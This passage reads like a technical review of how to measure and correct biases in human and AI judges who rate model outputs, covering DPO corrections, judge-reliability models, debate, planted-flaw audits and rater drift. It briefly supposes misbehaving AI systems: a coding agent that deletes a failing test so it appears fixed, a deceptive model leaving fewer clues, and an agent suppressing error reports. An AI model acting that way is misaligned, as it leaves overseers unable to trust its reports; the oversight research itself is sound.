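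The starting model, with half a billion parameters, used the two kinds of name about equally often. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of a woman's name to 0.96 and of a black-coded name to 0.99. Adding one bias coefficient per attribute, shared by all the judges, lowered these to 0.55 and 0.61. Adding individual coefficients as well made almost no difference (0.54 and 0.60), even though the individual estimates correlated at 0.95 and 0.98 with the judges' true biases. Individual estimates are therefore useful for assessing or comparing judges, but the shared coefficient determines how much bias the trained model picks up.

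The votes can't determine the shared coefficient, so the method needs an outside assumption. Ferrara and colleagues start training from the original model with all biases set to zero, which tends to preserve that model's behaviour. This works well for names because the original model was nearly balanced. It is harder to justify for length because the original model's answers may be too short.

On MultiPref, ordinary DPO lengthened the small model's answers from 289 tokens (pieces of words) to 385, while the corrected version lengthened them to between 335 and 341. R-DPO, a method designed specifically to correct for length, kept them to 311. Ferrara and colleagues argue that R-DPO overcorrected, because the resulting model predicted people's votes less accurately on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs. With their own method, the two accuracies were nearly equal, but that doesn't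 prove the method removed only bias. If longer answers are often better, a good model might predict votes more accurately on pairs that differ in length.

These corrections remove only the features the analyst specifies. When Ferrara and colleagues specified only one of the names' two attributes, the other stayed in the trained model. Lamparth and colleagues found that penalising length in training made a model's answers shorter but overconfident. A correction can also fail on new data. In one test in *One Bias After Another* (2026), a length correction raised the correlation between a reward model's scores and length from 0.37 to 0.44 on a benchmark not used to fit the correction.

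### Modelling unreliable and divergent judges

Many methods estimate how reliable each judge is, but not the direction of her bias. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares several, including one that multiplies the difference in quality between two outputs by the judge's precision. In logistic form, a judge with a precision of 2 chooses an output that is one logit better 88% of the time, and a judge with a precision of 0.5 does so 62% of the time.

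A model in which judges differ only in precision can't represent length bias, because changing a judge's precision never makes her favour the longer of two equally good answers. If most judges share the bias, the model may treat a judge who ignores length as unreliable because she disagrees with the others. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates judges' reliability while training a language model and gives suspicious votes less weight, so it probably has the same weakness.

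*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, instead adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well a judge's feedback is likely to match her real preferences, given what she knows. In a setting where judges were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factuality than those from existing methods. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) develop a theory of feedback from people who misunderstand what an AI system did. Suppose a judge prefers a coding agent's work because she believes it fixed a failing test, when it deleted the test. An analyst who knows about her belief can interpret her choice as support for fixing tests. Lang and Forré also work out when feedback remains ambiguous even with a model of the judge's beliefs.

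Other recent models allow for stable disagreement among judges. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) gives each judge a separate score for every item, then splits the scores into a consensus and individual departures from it. This distinguishes erratic judges from those who consistently prefer different items. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) adjusts each AI system's score for the age, ethnicity and politics of the people voting, then weights the groups to match the census. It treats differences between groups as preferences that a ranking should represent, whereas a bias correction would remove them.

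### Comparing human and AI judges with Bridge

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, avoid asking which part of a preference is bias and measure only how AI judges differ from people. Their framework, Bridge, assumes that

AI judge's score = m × human score + g × feature

where the scores are on hidden log-odds scales, m is a slope and g is the AI judge's extra liking for a feature such as length. For two answers, the human score is the strength of people's preference for one over the other, and the feature is the difference in length. The analyst gets the AI judge's probability for each possible verdict, from its output probabilities or by asking it many times, and converts these into a score. The analyst then fits a model that predicts human verdicts from that score and the features.

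Maia Polo and colleagues tested six AI judges on 2,780 rated responses from the BigGen Bench benchmark and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Fitted on 20 to 320 human labels, Bridge predicted human verdicts better than the judges' raw probabilities did, on average across the judges. Most of the gain came from rescaling the scores, without using any features.

With features included, the length coefficient was negative for all six judges on both datasets and ranged from −0.54 to −2.05 on Chatbot Arena. The researchers conclude that AI judges favour shorter answers than people do. Earlier work cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* had found the opposite. On Chatbot Arena, the AI judges also gave more credit than people did for bold text and less for creativity. In a smaller analysis of technical questions alone, none of the differences was statistically significant.

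The length result may be partly an artefact. Suppose an AI judge values length exactly as people do but also makes random errors. When it gives two answers the same score, people will tend to prefer the longer one, because length is a further clue to what they like when the score is noisy. Bridge's equation has no term for such errors, so the judge would appear to prefer short answers. The same argument could explain the creativity result, but not easily the bold text result, because the AI judges' coefficients for bold text have the opposite sign.

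Bridge treats human verdicts as the standard, so it would correct all six judges in favour of longer answers even if people choose them out of bias.

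## Errors that all judges share

Just as votes can't separate a shared preference for length from quality, scores can't reveal a bias that all judges share. For output i, judge j and any constant c,

θᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ = (θᵢ − c) + (bⱼ + c) + εᵢⱼ

If every judge were c points more generous and every output were c points worse, the scores would be the same. The scores therefore determine only the differences between the judges' biases, however many scores there are.

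Suppose four judges overrate answers by 10 points and a fifth scores them correctly. The panel's average is then 8 points too high. An analyst who treats that average as the truth will estimate a bias of +2 for each of the four and −8 for the fifth. A shrinkage weight of 2/3 reduces the fifth judge's estimated bias to −5.3, and subtracting it raises her accurate scores by 5.3 points. Correcting judges towards the panel's average moves them towards any error in that average, which in this example stays 8 points too high.

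Yes-or-no verdicts also can't show on their own whether judges are mostly right or mostly wrong. Suppose 20% of outputs are unsafe and every judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. If judges err independently, each pattern of verdicts would be just as common if 80% of outputs were unsafe and every judge had a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.1. Dawid and Skene's method settles on the first explanation because it starts by assuming that judges are nearly always right. That assumption is usually sensible, but agreement among the judges can't confirm it.

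### When another check adds nothing

People who doubt a label usually ask someone else to check it. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, work out when this helps. In their model, the log-odds that a reviewer supports the current label are w + d if the label is right and −w + d if it is wrong. The term w measures how well reviewers can tell right labels from wrong ones, and d measures how strongly a bias shared by all reviewers pushes them towards the current label.

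With w = 1 and no shared bias, reviewers support a right label 73% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time. If a shared bias adds d = 2 to the log-odds of supporting a wrong label, those log-odds rise from −1 to 1, and reviewers support the wrong label 73% of the time too.

An analyst who ignores the bias and treats the reviews as independent multiplies the odds that the label is right by 2.7 for each approval and divides them by 2.7 for each rejection. Seven approvals and three rejections, a typical result for this wrong label, raise the analyst's confidence in it from 50% to 98%. Yang and colleagues prove that whenever d is greater than w, confidence in the wrong label approaches 100% as reviews accumulate.

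Allowing for the bias prevents this false certainty, but more reviews still won't establish whether the label is right. Suppose that before any reviews, the label has a 50% chance of being right and, independently, the bias has a 20% chance of being present. "Right label, no bias" then has a 40% chance and "wrong label, bias" has a 10% chance. Because both predict 73% support, reviews never change their ratio of four to one. Enough reviews rule out the other two combinations, leaving the analyst 80% confident that the label is right. That figure depends entirely on the initial guess about how common the bias is, which can't be derived from the reviews.

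A new label from a different source can help if the bias affects that source less, relative to its accuracy. For example, a more careful labeller with w = 2 and the same d = 2 agrees with a right label 88% of the time and with a wrong, bias-supported one 50% of the time. If she disagrees, confidence in the current label falls from 80% to 49%. If her d were 4, she would agree with both kinds of label equally often, and asking her would be as useless as another review.

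After each judgement, JABER uses this model to choose whether to accept the label, request another review, get a new label, send the item to an arbiter or leave it unresolved. In simulations of 25 combinations of bias strengths, it reduced the expected cost of quality control by 0.6% to 13.2%, with an average of 4.65%. This cost includes penalties for wrong or unresolved labels as well as the checks themselves. The gains were generally larger when the shared bias made reviews uninformative but left new labels informative.

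Yang and colleagues tested JABER under favourable conditions. They generated the judgements from its own model, gave it the true strength of every bias, and made a wrong final label cost 80 times as much as a review. The 4.65% is relative to a method that already allows for shared bias but tracks the probability of a right label and the probability of bias separately, so it loses the connection between them. In six other simulated settings with the same penalties, JABER reduced costs by 2.5% to 11% compared with a method that assumes reviewers are independent. When a wrong label cost only 20 times as much as a review, JABER sometimes accepted more wrong labels than the independent method (30% compared with 18.5% in one setting), because further checks would have cost more than they were expected to save.

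Yang and colleagues also ran JABER on 40 factual claims, with language models as the reviewers. One claim falsely denied that *The Hobbit* came out on 21 September 1937. The first reviewer and the new labeller had both read a background note that gave the date as 22 September, and both supported the claim. JABER estimated a 76% probability that they were right, which was too low to accept given the penalties, so it sent the claim to an arbiter. The arbiter, which had not seen the note, looked up the date and got it right. JABER made no errors on the 40 claims. A simple rule of getting a new label and going to the arbiter if it differed from the first also made no errors, but cost more.

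In practice, agreement between judgements can be almost no evidence that they are right. In a test of AI judges on LLMBar's adversarial comparisons, later judgements supported the first choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong.

### People checking a model that is usually right

The AI system under review can cause a shared error if all the judges see its answer and trust it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

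In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, discussed each one with GPT-3.5, and answered again. The model's answers, collected beforehand, were right for three of each person's four questions. Half the participants also read arguments that the model had written for both options.

Discussion raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answers. When the model was wrong, participants were right in 72 of 192 cases, or 38%. Their overall accuracy implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. A majority vote would lower accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. If nine people each had an independent 38% chance of answering such a question correctly, the majority would be right only 23% of the time.

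The successes also depended partly on the model's inconsistency. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the conversation, though it had given the wrong one earlier. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. A model that made the same mistake every time, or that was trying to deceive, would produce fewer such clues.

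Participants who read arguments for both options scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved from before to after the discussion. The arguments did raise accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. In it, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks for at least $840. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. Half of them also got a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up.

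The list didn't improve accuracy. Participants who had it scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Ten other people, who did their own research without seeing an AI answer, also scored 73%. Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though the increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones. The list reduced the increase for right answers but not for wrong ones. Confidence in wrong answers still rose in a later wave of participants, who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

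Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Alternatively, some questions may mislead everyone. If online sources point towards the wrong answer on the same questions that GPT-4 gets wrong, people would become more confident in that answer without any bias towards the model. Researchers could only separate the two explanations by checking how unaided people did on those questions, and ten people are too few for a firm comparison. Either way, the judges err on the same items and in the same direction, so averaging their judgements won't remove the errors.

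These results are less encouraging than those of an earlier study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people talking to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts from that study and found that, on MMLU's factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they did not. Accuracy was highest when they sent none, according to the conference version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (2026).

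Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not she knows the answer. She will score 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79% and beat the model without detecting any flaws in its reasoning. Her advantage disappears once the model knows everything she does. The evidence that participants did this is indirect, because hard questions could cause both long conversations and wrong answers. The reanalysis also found no such pattern on the study's other task, answering questions about stories that participants had no time to read in full.

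### Procedures that tolerate unknown errors

If a shared bias can't be measured, a developer might still limit the damage it does. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute takes this approach to debate, a method in which two AI systems argue and a human judges. One system, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, attacks it. The full argument would be too long for people to check, so they answer only a few of the smaller questions it depends on.

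Irving assumes that people wrongly answer at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which answers are wrong. He then lets Bob choose a rule for rejecting human answers, which may cover at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ. Whenever the rule applies, Bob can replace the answer with anything he likes.

If both debaters reason perfectly, Alice wins only when her argument would hold up under any set of human errors within Bob's allowance. The people's actual errors are one such set, so they can't be the reason she wins. If her case depends on a single human answer, Bob can win by rejecting that answer, provided the question falls within his allowance. If she has several lines of argument and no permitted rule defeats them all, she wins. The developer needs to know a limit on how often people are wrong, but doesn't have to estimate the direction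 of anyone's bias.

Choosing the question distribution μ is difficult. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but the debaters could steer towards strange questions that fall mostly within that 1%. The low error rate would then give no assurance about the debate. If ε allowed Bob to reject answers to 1% of ordinary questions, he could reject nearly all the answers that mattered, and Alice could hardly prove anything. Developers can instead measure the distribution of questions that trained debaters produce, but they would still be assuming that people are rarely wrong on those questions.

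Bob's rule would also be too large to write down, because it would have to cover every possible question. Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob to decide, for each question separately, whether to reject the human answer. Testing the copy on random questions from μ would show whether it rejects too many answers. But the copy would need to have worked out a great deal before the debate began, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid that.

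Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asked how anyone could set ε by experiment when many questions have no known right answer to check people's answers against. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on larger teams with more expertise and time, and can use these to estimate the error rate if they know μ. Otherwise, he suggested, they could raise ε until debate stops making progress on useful work, and then lower it slightly. He conceded that this second option "isn't amazing".

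The first reply works for errors that more effort would remove. If the larger team shares the original judges' mistake, the comparison won't reveal it, for the same reason that an expert panel can hide a bias. The second reply gives the largest error rate at which the procedure is still useful. People's real error rate could be higher, and the tuning would not reveal it.

### Evidence from outside the panel

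To measure a shared bias, an analyst needs answers that don't depend on the judges' opinions, and usually has to get them from tasks that are easier to check than the ones that matter. If the shared bias is b₁ on the easier-to-check tasks and b₂ on the tasks that matter, subtracting b₁ from the scores on the latter leaves a bias of b₂ − b₁. This is smaller in size than b₂ only if b₁ has the same sign as b₂ and is less than twice as large. For example, if judges overrate answers on the tasks that matter by 10 points, subtracting a measured bias of 6 would leave the scores 4 points too high, while subtracting 25 would leave them 15 points too low.

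Results from planted flaws apply to the flaws that real systems produce only if judges miss both about equally often. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried to make this more plausible for a set of science problems. GPT-4 drafted wrong solutions to 198 problems, and specialists, most with doctorates, revised 165 of the solutions, aiming for mistakes that would fool a non-expert with internet access. Recchia and colleagues still warn that their mix of errors may differ from the mix a deceptive model would produce.

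Detection rates vary widely with the task. Programmers who checked competition code caught 98% of the solutions in which GPT-4 had planted a bug. A clinician who checked GPT-4's reasoning on difficult medical questions caught only 44% of the flawed answers, where the errors were the model's own mistakes rather than planted ones. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of planting, because the subject matter also differed. But a developer who had measured people's sensitivity on the code and applied it to medicine would have greatly overestimated how many flawed answers the clinician would catch.

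A judge can reach the right verdict without finding the flaw. Recchia and colleagues had programmers assess explanations of whether code worked. An independent programmer's account of what was wrong with an explanation matched the reference account 60% of the time when the explanation reached the wrong verdict on the code, but only 26% of the time when it reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. Some of the mismatches may reflect ambiguity about what the flaw was, but an audit that records only judges' verdicts will not detect when they have missed the flaw.

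Tasks that specialists can check offer more natural errors. A developer can have ordinary judges assess answers that only specialists can verify, and measure the judges' bias against the specialists' labels. The measured bias carries over to questions that specialists can't check only if the specialists don't share the judges' error and the judges' bias doesn't change as questions get harder. The second condition is doubtful if people defer more to an AI system when they understand less.

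The medical questions show how hard the first condition is to meet. Clinicians could look things up and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, but on 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two who answered chose the official answer. The official answer may have been wrong, British and American practice may have differed, or both clinicians may have been mistaken. They had also read GPT-4's answer. Partway through, Recchia and colleagues told them that the model did badly on these questions. The clinician who had answered every question then matched the official answer 58% of the time, up from 46%, and agreed with the model less often. This suggests that this clinician had been deferring to the model, although the questions before and after the warning were different and the other clinicians showed no such change.

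Judges' errors can be measured against later outcomes, such as the 8% of a coding agent's approved changes that then fail in use, without relying on expert opinion. Even if the outcomes measure the right thing and cover rejected items, the measured bias will apply to tasks whose results arrive late or never only if judges make the same errors on them as on tasks with quick results. Judges who are well calibrated on whether code will crash this week may still be far too trusting about whether its design will cause trouble in five years. The system must also be unable to influence the measurement, since an agent that can suppress error reports will appear to have fewer failures.

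Planted flaws are useful when a developer needs to know whether judges would catch a specific danger, since natural examples may be too rare to measure this. For everyday quality, specialist checks or outcomes are usually better. If several sources give similar estimates of the bias, it is more believable that the estimate also holds for tasks that can't be checked, but the sources could all differ from those tasks in the same way.

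### Values and errors

These sources all assume there is a right answer to find. The ambiguity is more fundamental when the question is what people want. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that we can't separate a person's values from their errors by observing behaviour alone, because any behaviour fits many combinations of the two.

Suppose a judge chooses the more flattering of two answers 80% of the time. She may like flattery and usually pick the answer she prefers. She may want accuracy but be swayed by flattery. She may even dislike flattery but choose so badly that she usually picks the answer she likes less. All three explanations predict the same choices, so collecting more of her choices can't show which is right, yet they imply opposite corrections.

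Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account of a person's behaviour also fails, because some of the simplest accounts are absurd. In one of them, a person values doing exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. A realistic account, with human values and a separate list of human weaknesses, is more complicated.

People work out one another's values every day, but they rely on assumptions that behaviour alone doesn't establish. If a friend loses at chess, we conclude that she wanted to win and played badly because we assume that she is like us. This everyday success is a common objection to the argument that behaviour alone can't reveal values, but it shows only that reasonable assumptions can solve the problem in practice.

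Another reply is to ask the judge. If she says on reflection that she wanted accuracy and regrets choosing flattery, this is good evidence of an error. Chew and colleagues used self-review in much this way. Her statement is also behaviour, so somebody has to decide that her considered answer counts for more than her first choice. Most people would accept that assumption, but it will fail if she says what she thinks the researcher wants to hear.

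The missing assumptions can also come from knowing how people make mistakes. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, points out that tiredness and haste tend to produce scattered errors, while manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. He proposes that AI systems study these patterns and use them to interpret human feedback. He accepts that the systems would already need to be aligned enough to try to do this research well, and that people would have to verify this first.

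The argument matters little when a judge is deciding whether a program runs, because her values don't affect the answer. It matters a great deal for ratings of helpfulness or offensiveness, where an analyst who subtracts a "bias" is deciding which of the judge's reactions count as her values. The analyst should state that decision so that others can dispute it.

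## Testing whether a bias is stable enough to correct

The corrections so far assume that a judge has the same bias when the analyst measures it as when the analyst corrects her scores. But a developer may audit a judge in March and correct her scores in June, or audit her on medical answers and correct her scores on code. If b₁ is a judge's true bias in the first setting and b₂ is her true bias in the second, the stability of the bias is the correlation ρ between b₁ and b₂ across judges. When ρ is 1, judges keep their positions relative to one another, and when ρ is 0, a judge's old bias doesn't help predict her new one.

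### How stable a bias has to be

Suppose true biases have the same mean μ and variance τ² in both settings. The analyst predicts a judge's new bias as μ + k(d̄ − μ), where d̄ is her mean error in the old audit and k is a weight. The expected squared error of this prediction is

τ² − 2kρτ² + k²(τ² + σ²/n)

The first term is the variance of the new biases, the last comes from the variance of the audit results, and the middle one comes from the covariance between the two, ρτ². The expression is smallest when

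k = ρτ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

This is ρ times w, the ordinary empirical Bayes weight. An analyst who assumes full stability uses w itself, and the expected squared error becomes

τ²(1 + w − 2ρw)

Subtracting the pooled mean from everyone's scores leaves τ², so the individual correction is better only if 2ρw > w, which means ρ must exceed 1/2. This threshold does not depend on how many items the analyst audited.

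The table gives the variance of the bias that remains after correction, using the variances from the six-reviewer example (τ² = 32 and a sampling variance of 16).

| Stability (ρ) | Pooled mean | Old weight (0.67) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 10.67 | 10.67 (weight 0.67) |
| 0.8 | 32 | 19.2 | 18.3 (weight 0.53) |
| 0.5 | 32 | 32 | 26.67 (weight 0.33) |
| 0.2 | 32 | 44.8 | 31.1 (weight 0.13) |
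| 0 | 32 | 53.3 | 32 (weight 0) |

An analyst who subtracts raw mean errors without shrinking them needs more stability still. With these variances, ρ would have to exceed 0.75.

Auditing more items in the old setting doesn't make up for instability. At ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of old items leaves a variance of 24. One audited item from the new setting would leave 26.2, slightly less than the nine old items leave, and two would leave 22.2, which is lower than the variance with any number of old items.

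The correlation also can't reveal a change that affects all judges equally. If everyone's bias rises by 5 points, ρ is still 1, but the corrected scores will all be 5 points too high. The analyst has to check separately whether the pooled mean has changed.

### A held-out test

The most direct test of stability is to estimate biases in one period and see how well they predict errors in the next:

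1. Audit the same judges in two periods, using different random items each time. Estimate μ, τ², σ² and each judge's bias from the first period alone.
2. Use these estimates to predict each judge's mean error in the second period.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of mean errors, then divide it by √(w₁w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the empirical Bayes weights for the two periods. The result is an estimate of ρ.
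4. Compare the average squared error of three predictions for the second period: zero, the pooled mean and the individual estimates.

The items must differ between the two periods because a judge's reaction to a particular answer can recur when she sees it again, which would look like stable bias. The same panel should supply the reference labels in both periods, or a change in the panel's own bias will look like a change in the judges' bias.

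The third step allows for noise, which lowers the observed correlation. If both weights are 2/3, perfectly stable biases would give an observed correlation of only 0.67, and an observed correlation of 0.33 would mean that ρ is 0.5. The analyst can also fit a straight line that predicts the second set of mean errors from the first. Its slope estimates the best weight directly, even if the spread of biases has changed between periods.

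In the fourth step, noise in the second audit adds the same expected amount to all three averages, so it doesn't systematically affect their ranking. With the variances above and a pooled mean of 2 points, the expected squared error is 52 with no correction and 48 with the pooled mean. With individual estimates and the old weight, it is 26.7 if biases are fully stable and 48 if ρ is 0.5.

The test needs many judges. With 50 judges, nine items per judge in each period and a true ρ of 0.5, the estimate of ρ has a standard error of about 0.19. With six judges, the standard error would be about 0.6, too large for the estimate to be useful. A small team has to use a value of ρ from earlier projects, or audit often enough that the value of ρ hardly matters.

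### Separating the judge from the task and the period

A low ρ can have more than one cause. A simple model divides a judge's bias into a stable part, a part specific to the task and a part specific to the period:

bias of judge j on task k in period t = μ + aⱼ + cⱼₖ + uⱼₜ

Suppose the variances of the last three terms are 16, 10 and 6, for a total of 32. The correlation between periods on the same task is (16 + 10)/32 = 0.81. The correlation between tasks in the same period is (16 + 6)/32 = 0.69. If both the task and the period change, only the stable part carries over, and the correlation falls to 16/32 = 0.5.

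An analyst who audits judges on medical answers in March and on code in June can't tell whether the change of task or the passage of time lowered the correlation. Judge-by-task effects require a separate correction for each task, while drift requires frequent audits. To estimate the two variances separately, the analyst needs to audit the same judges on at least two tasks in at least two periods.

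In Sunkavalli's essay scores from AI judges, whether a judge's bias is stable depends heavily on what counts as a different task. On the Brazilian essays, the variance between judges was 4,048, and the extra variance from judges treating topics differently was 245. These figures imply a correlation of 0.94 between judges' severity on one topic and their severity on another, so one audit could cover all eight topics.

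The AI judges' severity carried over poorly to other essays and scoring rules. For the 11 judges that scored both the Brazilian and the English essays, the correlation between severity on the two collections is only 0.31, calculated from Sunkavalli's published averages. Between pairs of the four English essay sets, it ranges from −0.04 to 0.88. With 11 judges, each correlation is a rough estimate, but several are well below the threshold of 1/2. The Brazilian and English collections differ in language, rubric, scale and human markers, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters most.

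The rubric alone can have a large effect. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score on the Brazilian essays instead of five separate ones, the judges' severities shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. Rewording the English rubric also changed the judges' ranking by severity (a rank correlation of 0.56), while rewording the Portuguese one had less effect (0.89). People may be less sensitive to wording than language models are, but the old estimates may no longer apply after a developer changes the instructions.

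### New versions of an AI judge

A developer may calibrate an AI judge against human scores and later switch to a newer version. Sunkavalli's pre-registered audit included five such switches. The table gives each version's average error on the Brazilian essays, which were scored from 0 to 1,000.

| Change of version | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 | −56 |
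| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 | −189 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 | −147 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | +30 | −40 |

All five shifts were larger than chance could explain, and they had no common direction.

These figures provide a small held-out test. With no correction, the new versions' average scores have a typical error of 112 points. Correcting each new version by its predecessor's bias reduces the error to 90 points, while correcting all of them by the five old versions' average bias of 80 points reduces it to 66. The predecessor's bias works less well than the average because the old and new biases are almost uncorrelated (0.03). Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and Sonnet 4.5 appears in two of them, but they offer no support for carrying a correction over from one version to the next.

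Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would change while agreement with human scores stayed the same, but agreement changed detectably in four of the five cases. A developer who monitored agreement might therefore have noticed a change, but would not have learned the direction or size of the shift in severity.

Having both versions score a fixed set of essays is more informative. In an analysis that was not pre-registered, Sunkavalli found that 20 essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two Opus versions took about 100 essays. The change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would make the same set of essays appear 133 points worse. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays would shrink this false change to 13 points or less in 95% of cases. The comparison is possible only while both versions are available, and Sonnet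 4's provider blocked access to it partway through the study.

### How much people drift

In *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, Uto (2022) recruited ten people to mark 134 student essays in random order over four days. Uto's model extends the many-facet Rasch model by giving each marker a separate severity for each day. In the model, a marker's severity on one day is normally distributed around her severity on the day before. Each marker has her own standard deviation for these daily changes, which measures how much her severity drifts.

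Six of the ten markers were roughly stable. Two became more severe after the first day and one became more lenient over the first three. The remaining marker's severity went from −0.58 to −0.94, −0.56 and −0.36, on a scale where essay quality has an SD of 1. Uto's estimates for the first and last days correlate at 0.91 across the ten markers. That would easily justify correcting each marker individually, but some of the stability comes from the model, which pulls each day's estimate towards those of neighbouring days, and the data cover only four days.

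Uto also asked three other people to change their severity deliberately from day to day. Their estimated daily changes in severity had SDs of 0.33 to 0.72, compared with 0.10 to 0.37 for the ordinary markers. In simulations with two markers per essay, linking severity across days reduced the typical error in the severity estimates from 0.40 to 0.28. The simulated severities followed the model's assumptions, so the improvement with real markers could be smaller. Uto cites earlier studies that also found both stable markers and markers whose severity changed gradually.

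Like severity, discrimination (how strongly ratings respond to differences between items) can change as people work. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, model this change and also allow a rating to depend on the previous item. They fitted the model to ratings by 100 people who each smelled ten odours. Discrimination rose by about 28% between the first odour and the eighth or ninth. Some people's ratings seemed to depend heavily on the previous odour, but even their 95% intervals included no effect.

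If the same warm-up happens with AI outputs, a judge will bunch her scores more at the start of a session than later. A correction fitted to short audit sessions would then be wrong for long ones. But the sequence effects in the odour data were minor, and adding them improved the model's fit far less than letting the ratings of particular odours vary by person and by question.

### Scoring the same outputs again

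Asking a judge to rescore old outputs can reveal drift in her bias without reference labels. Subtracting her old score from her new one cancels the output's true quality θ and any private reaction to the output that recurs, leaving the change in her bias plus noise. With the noise variances from the start of the report (80 for private reactions and 64 for momentary lapses), rescoring 20 outputs gives the estimated change in bias a standard error of 2.5 points. Using 20 different outputs in each period would give a standard error of 3.8 points, even with perfect reference labels.

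Having a judge score the same outputs again shows only whether her bias has changed, so the analyst still needs an audit to measure its current size. The judge must also have forgotten her first scores, or she may repeat them and hide a change.

A test for drift should use the average change between the two scores instead of how often they differ. A judge with a constant bias and a lot of noise will often contradict herself, while one who adds 5 points to every score the second time has drifted but ranks the outputs exactly as before. Because noise also lowers agreement, the moderate agreement between one person's image ratings six months apart is weak evidence of drift by itself.

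### Updating the estimate every week

If biases drift gradually, the analyst can treat each judge's bias as a random walk, which means that it changes by a random amount each week. Suppose the weekly changes have a variance of 4, and the analyst audits nine items a week, with a sampling variance of 16. If V is the variance of the error in last week's estimate, the update has three steps:

1. Add 4 to V, because the bias may have changed since last week.
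2. Calculate the weight on the new audit, K = (V + 4)/(V + 4 + 16).
3. Move the estimate by K times the difference between the new mean error and the old estimate. The new variance is 16K.

After about five weeks, K settles at a constant value. Substituting V = 16K into the second step gives 4K² + K − 1 = 0, so K is 0.39. If last week's estimate was +8 and this week's mean error is +13, the new estimate is 8 + 0.39 × 5, or about +10. The variance of the estimate's error settles at 6.2, compared with 16 for the latest audit alone. Last week's audit counts 61% as much as this week's, and the one before that counts 37% as much.

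The analyst can estimate the weekly drift variance from past audits. The expected squared difference between two mean errors g weeks apart is

2 × 16 + 4g

which is 36 for audits one week apart and 64 for audits eight weeks apart. The drift variance is the slope of this line. Most judges have too few audits to estimate their own slope, so the analyst should pool them or, like Uto, combine each judge's record with a prior that favours small drift.

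The developer can use the same model to help decide how often to audit. If the error in the estimated bias should have an SD of no more than 4 points, one audit of nine items every two weeks is just enough. Each new audit then gets a weight of 0.5, and the variance of the error rises from 8 just after an audit to 16 (an SD of 4 points) just before the next.

A random walk is a poor model for long gaps because it implies that judges' biases keep spreading apart. If the variance between judges instead stays at 32, biases must tend to return to the mean, and weekly changes of the same size lower ρ by about 6.5% a week. After about ten weeks, ρ has fallen to 1/2, and an old correction that still uses the original weight is no better than the pooled mean.

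The weekly update is too slow for sudden changes. If a reviewer's bias jumps by 10 points, the estimate will reflect only 77% of the change after three weeks. When a weekly mean error differs from the previous estimate by more than 10 points, about twice the typical difference, the analyst should look for a cause and audit more items immediately. New instructions, a new interface or a new AI version are reasons to re-audit before using the old estimate.

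If individual bias estimates no longer predict held-out errors from the next period better than the pooled mean does, the analyst should go back to the pooled correction. If the pooled mean predicts those errors no better than assuming zero bias, the analyst should leave the scores uncorrected.

### When bad outputs become rare

A judge's threshold can move because the outputs have changed. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on searches for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. In experiments, making targets rarer raised the share people missed from 10% to as much as 30% or 40%. People could still distinguish targets from other items about as well when targets were rare, but they required more evidence before reporting one.

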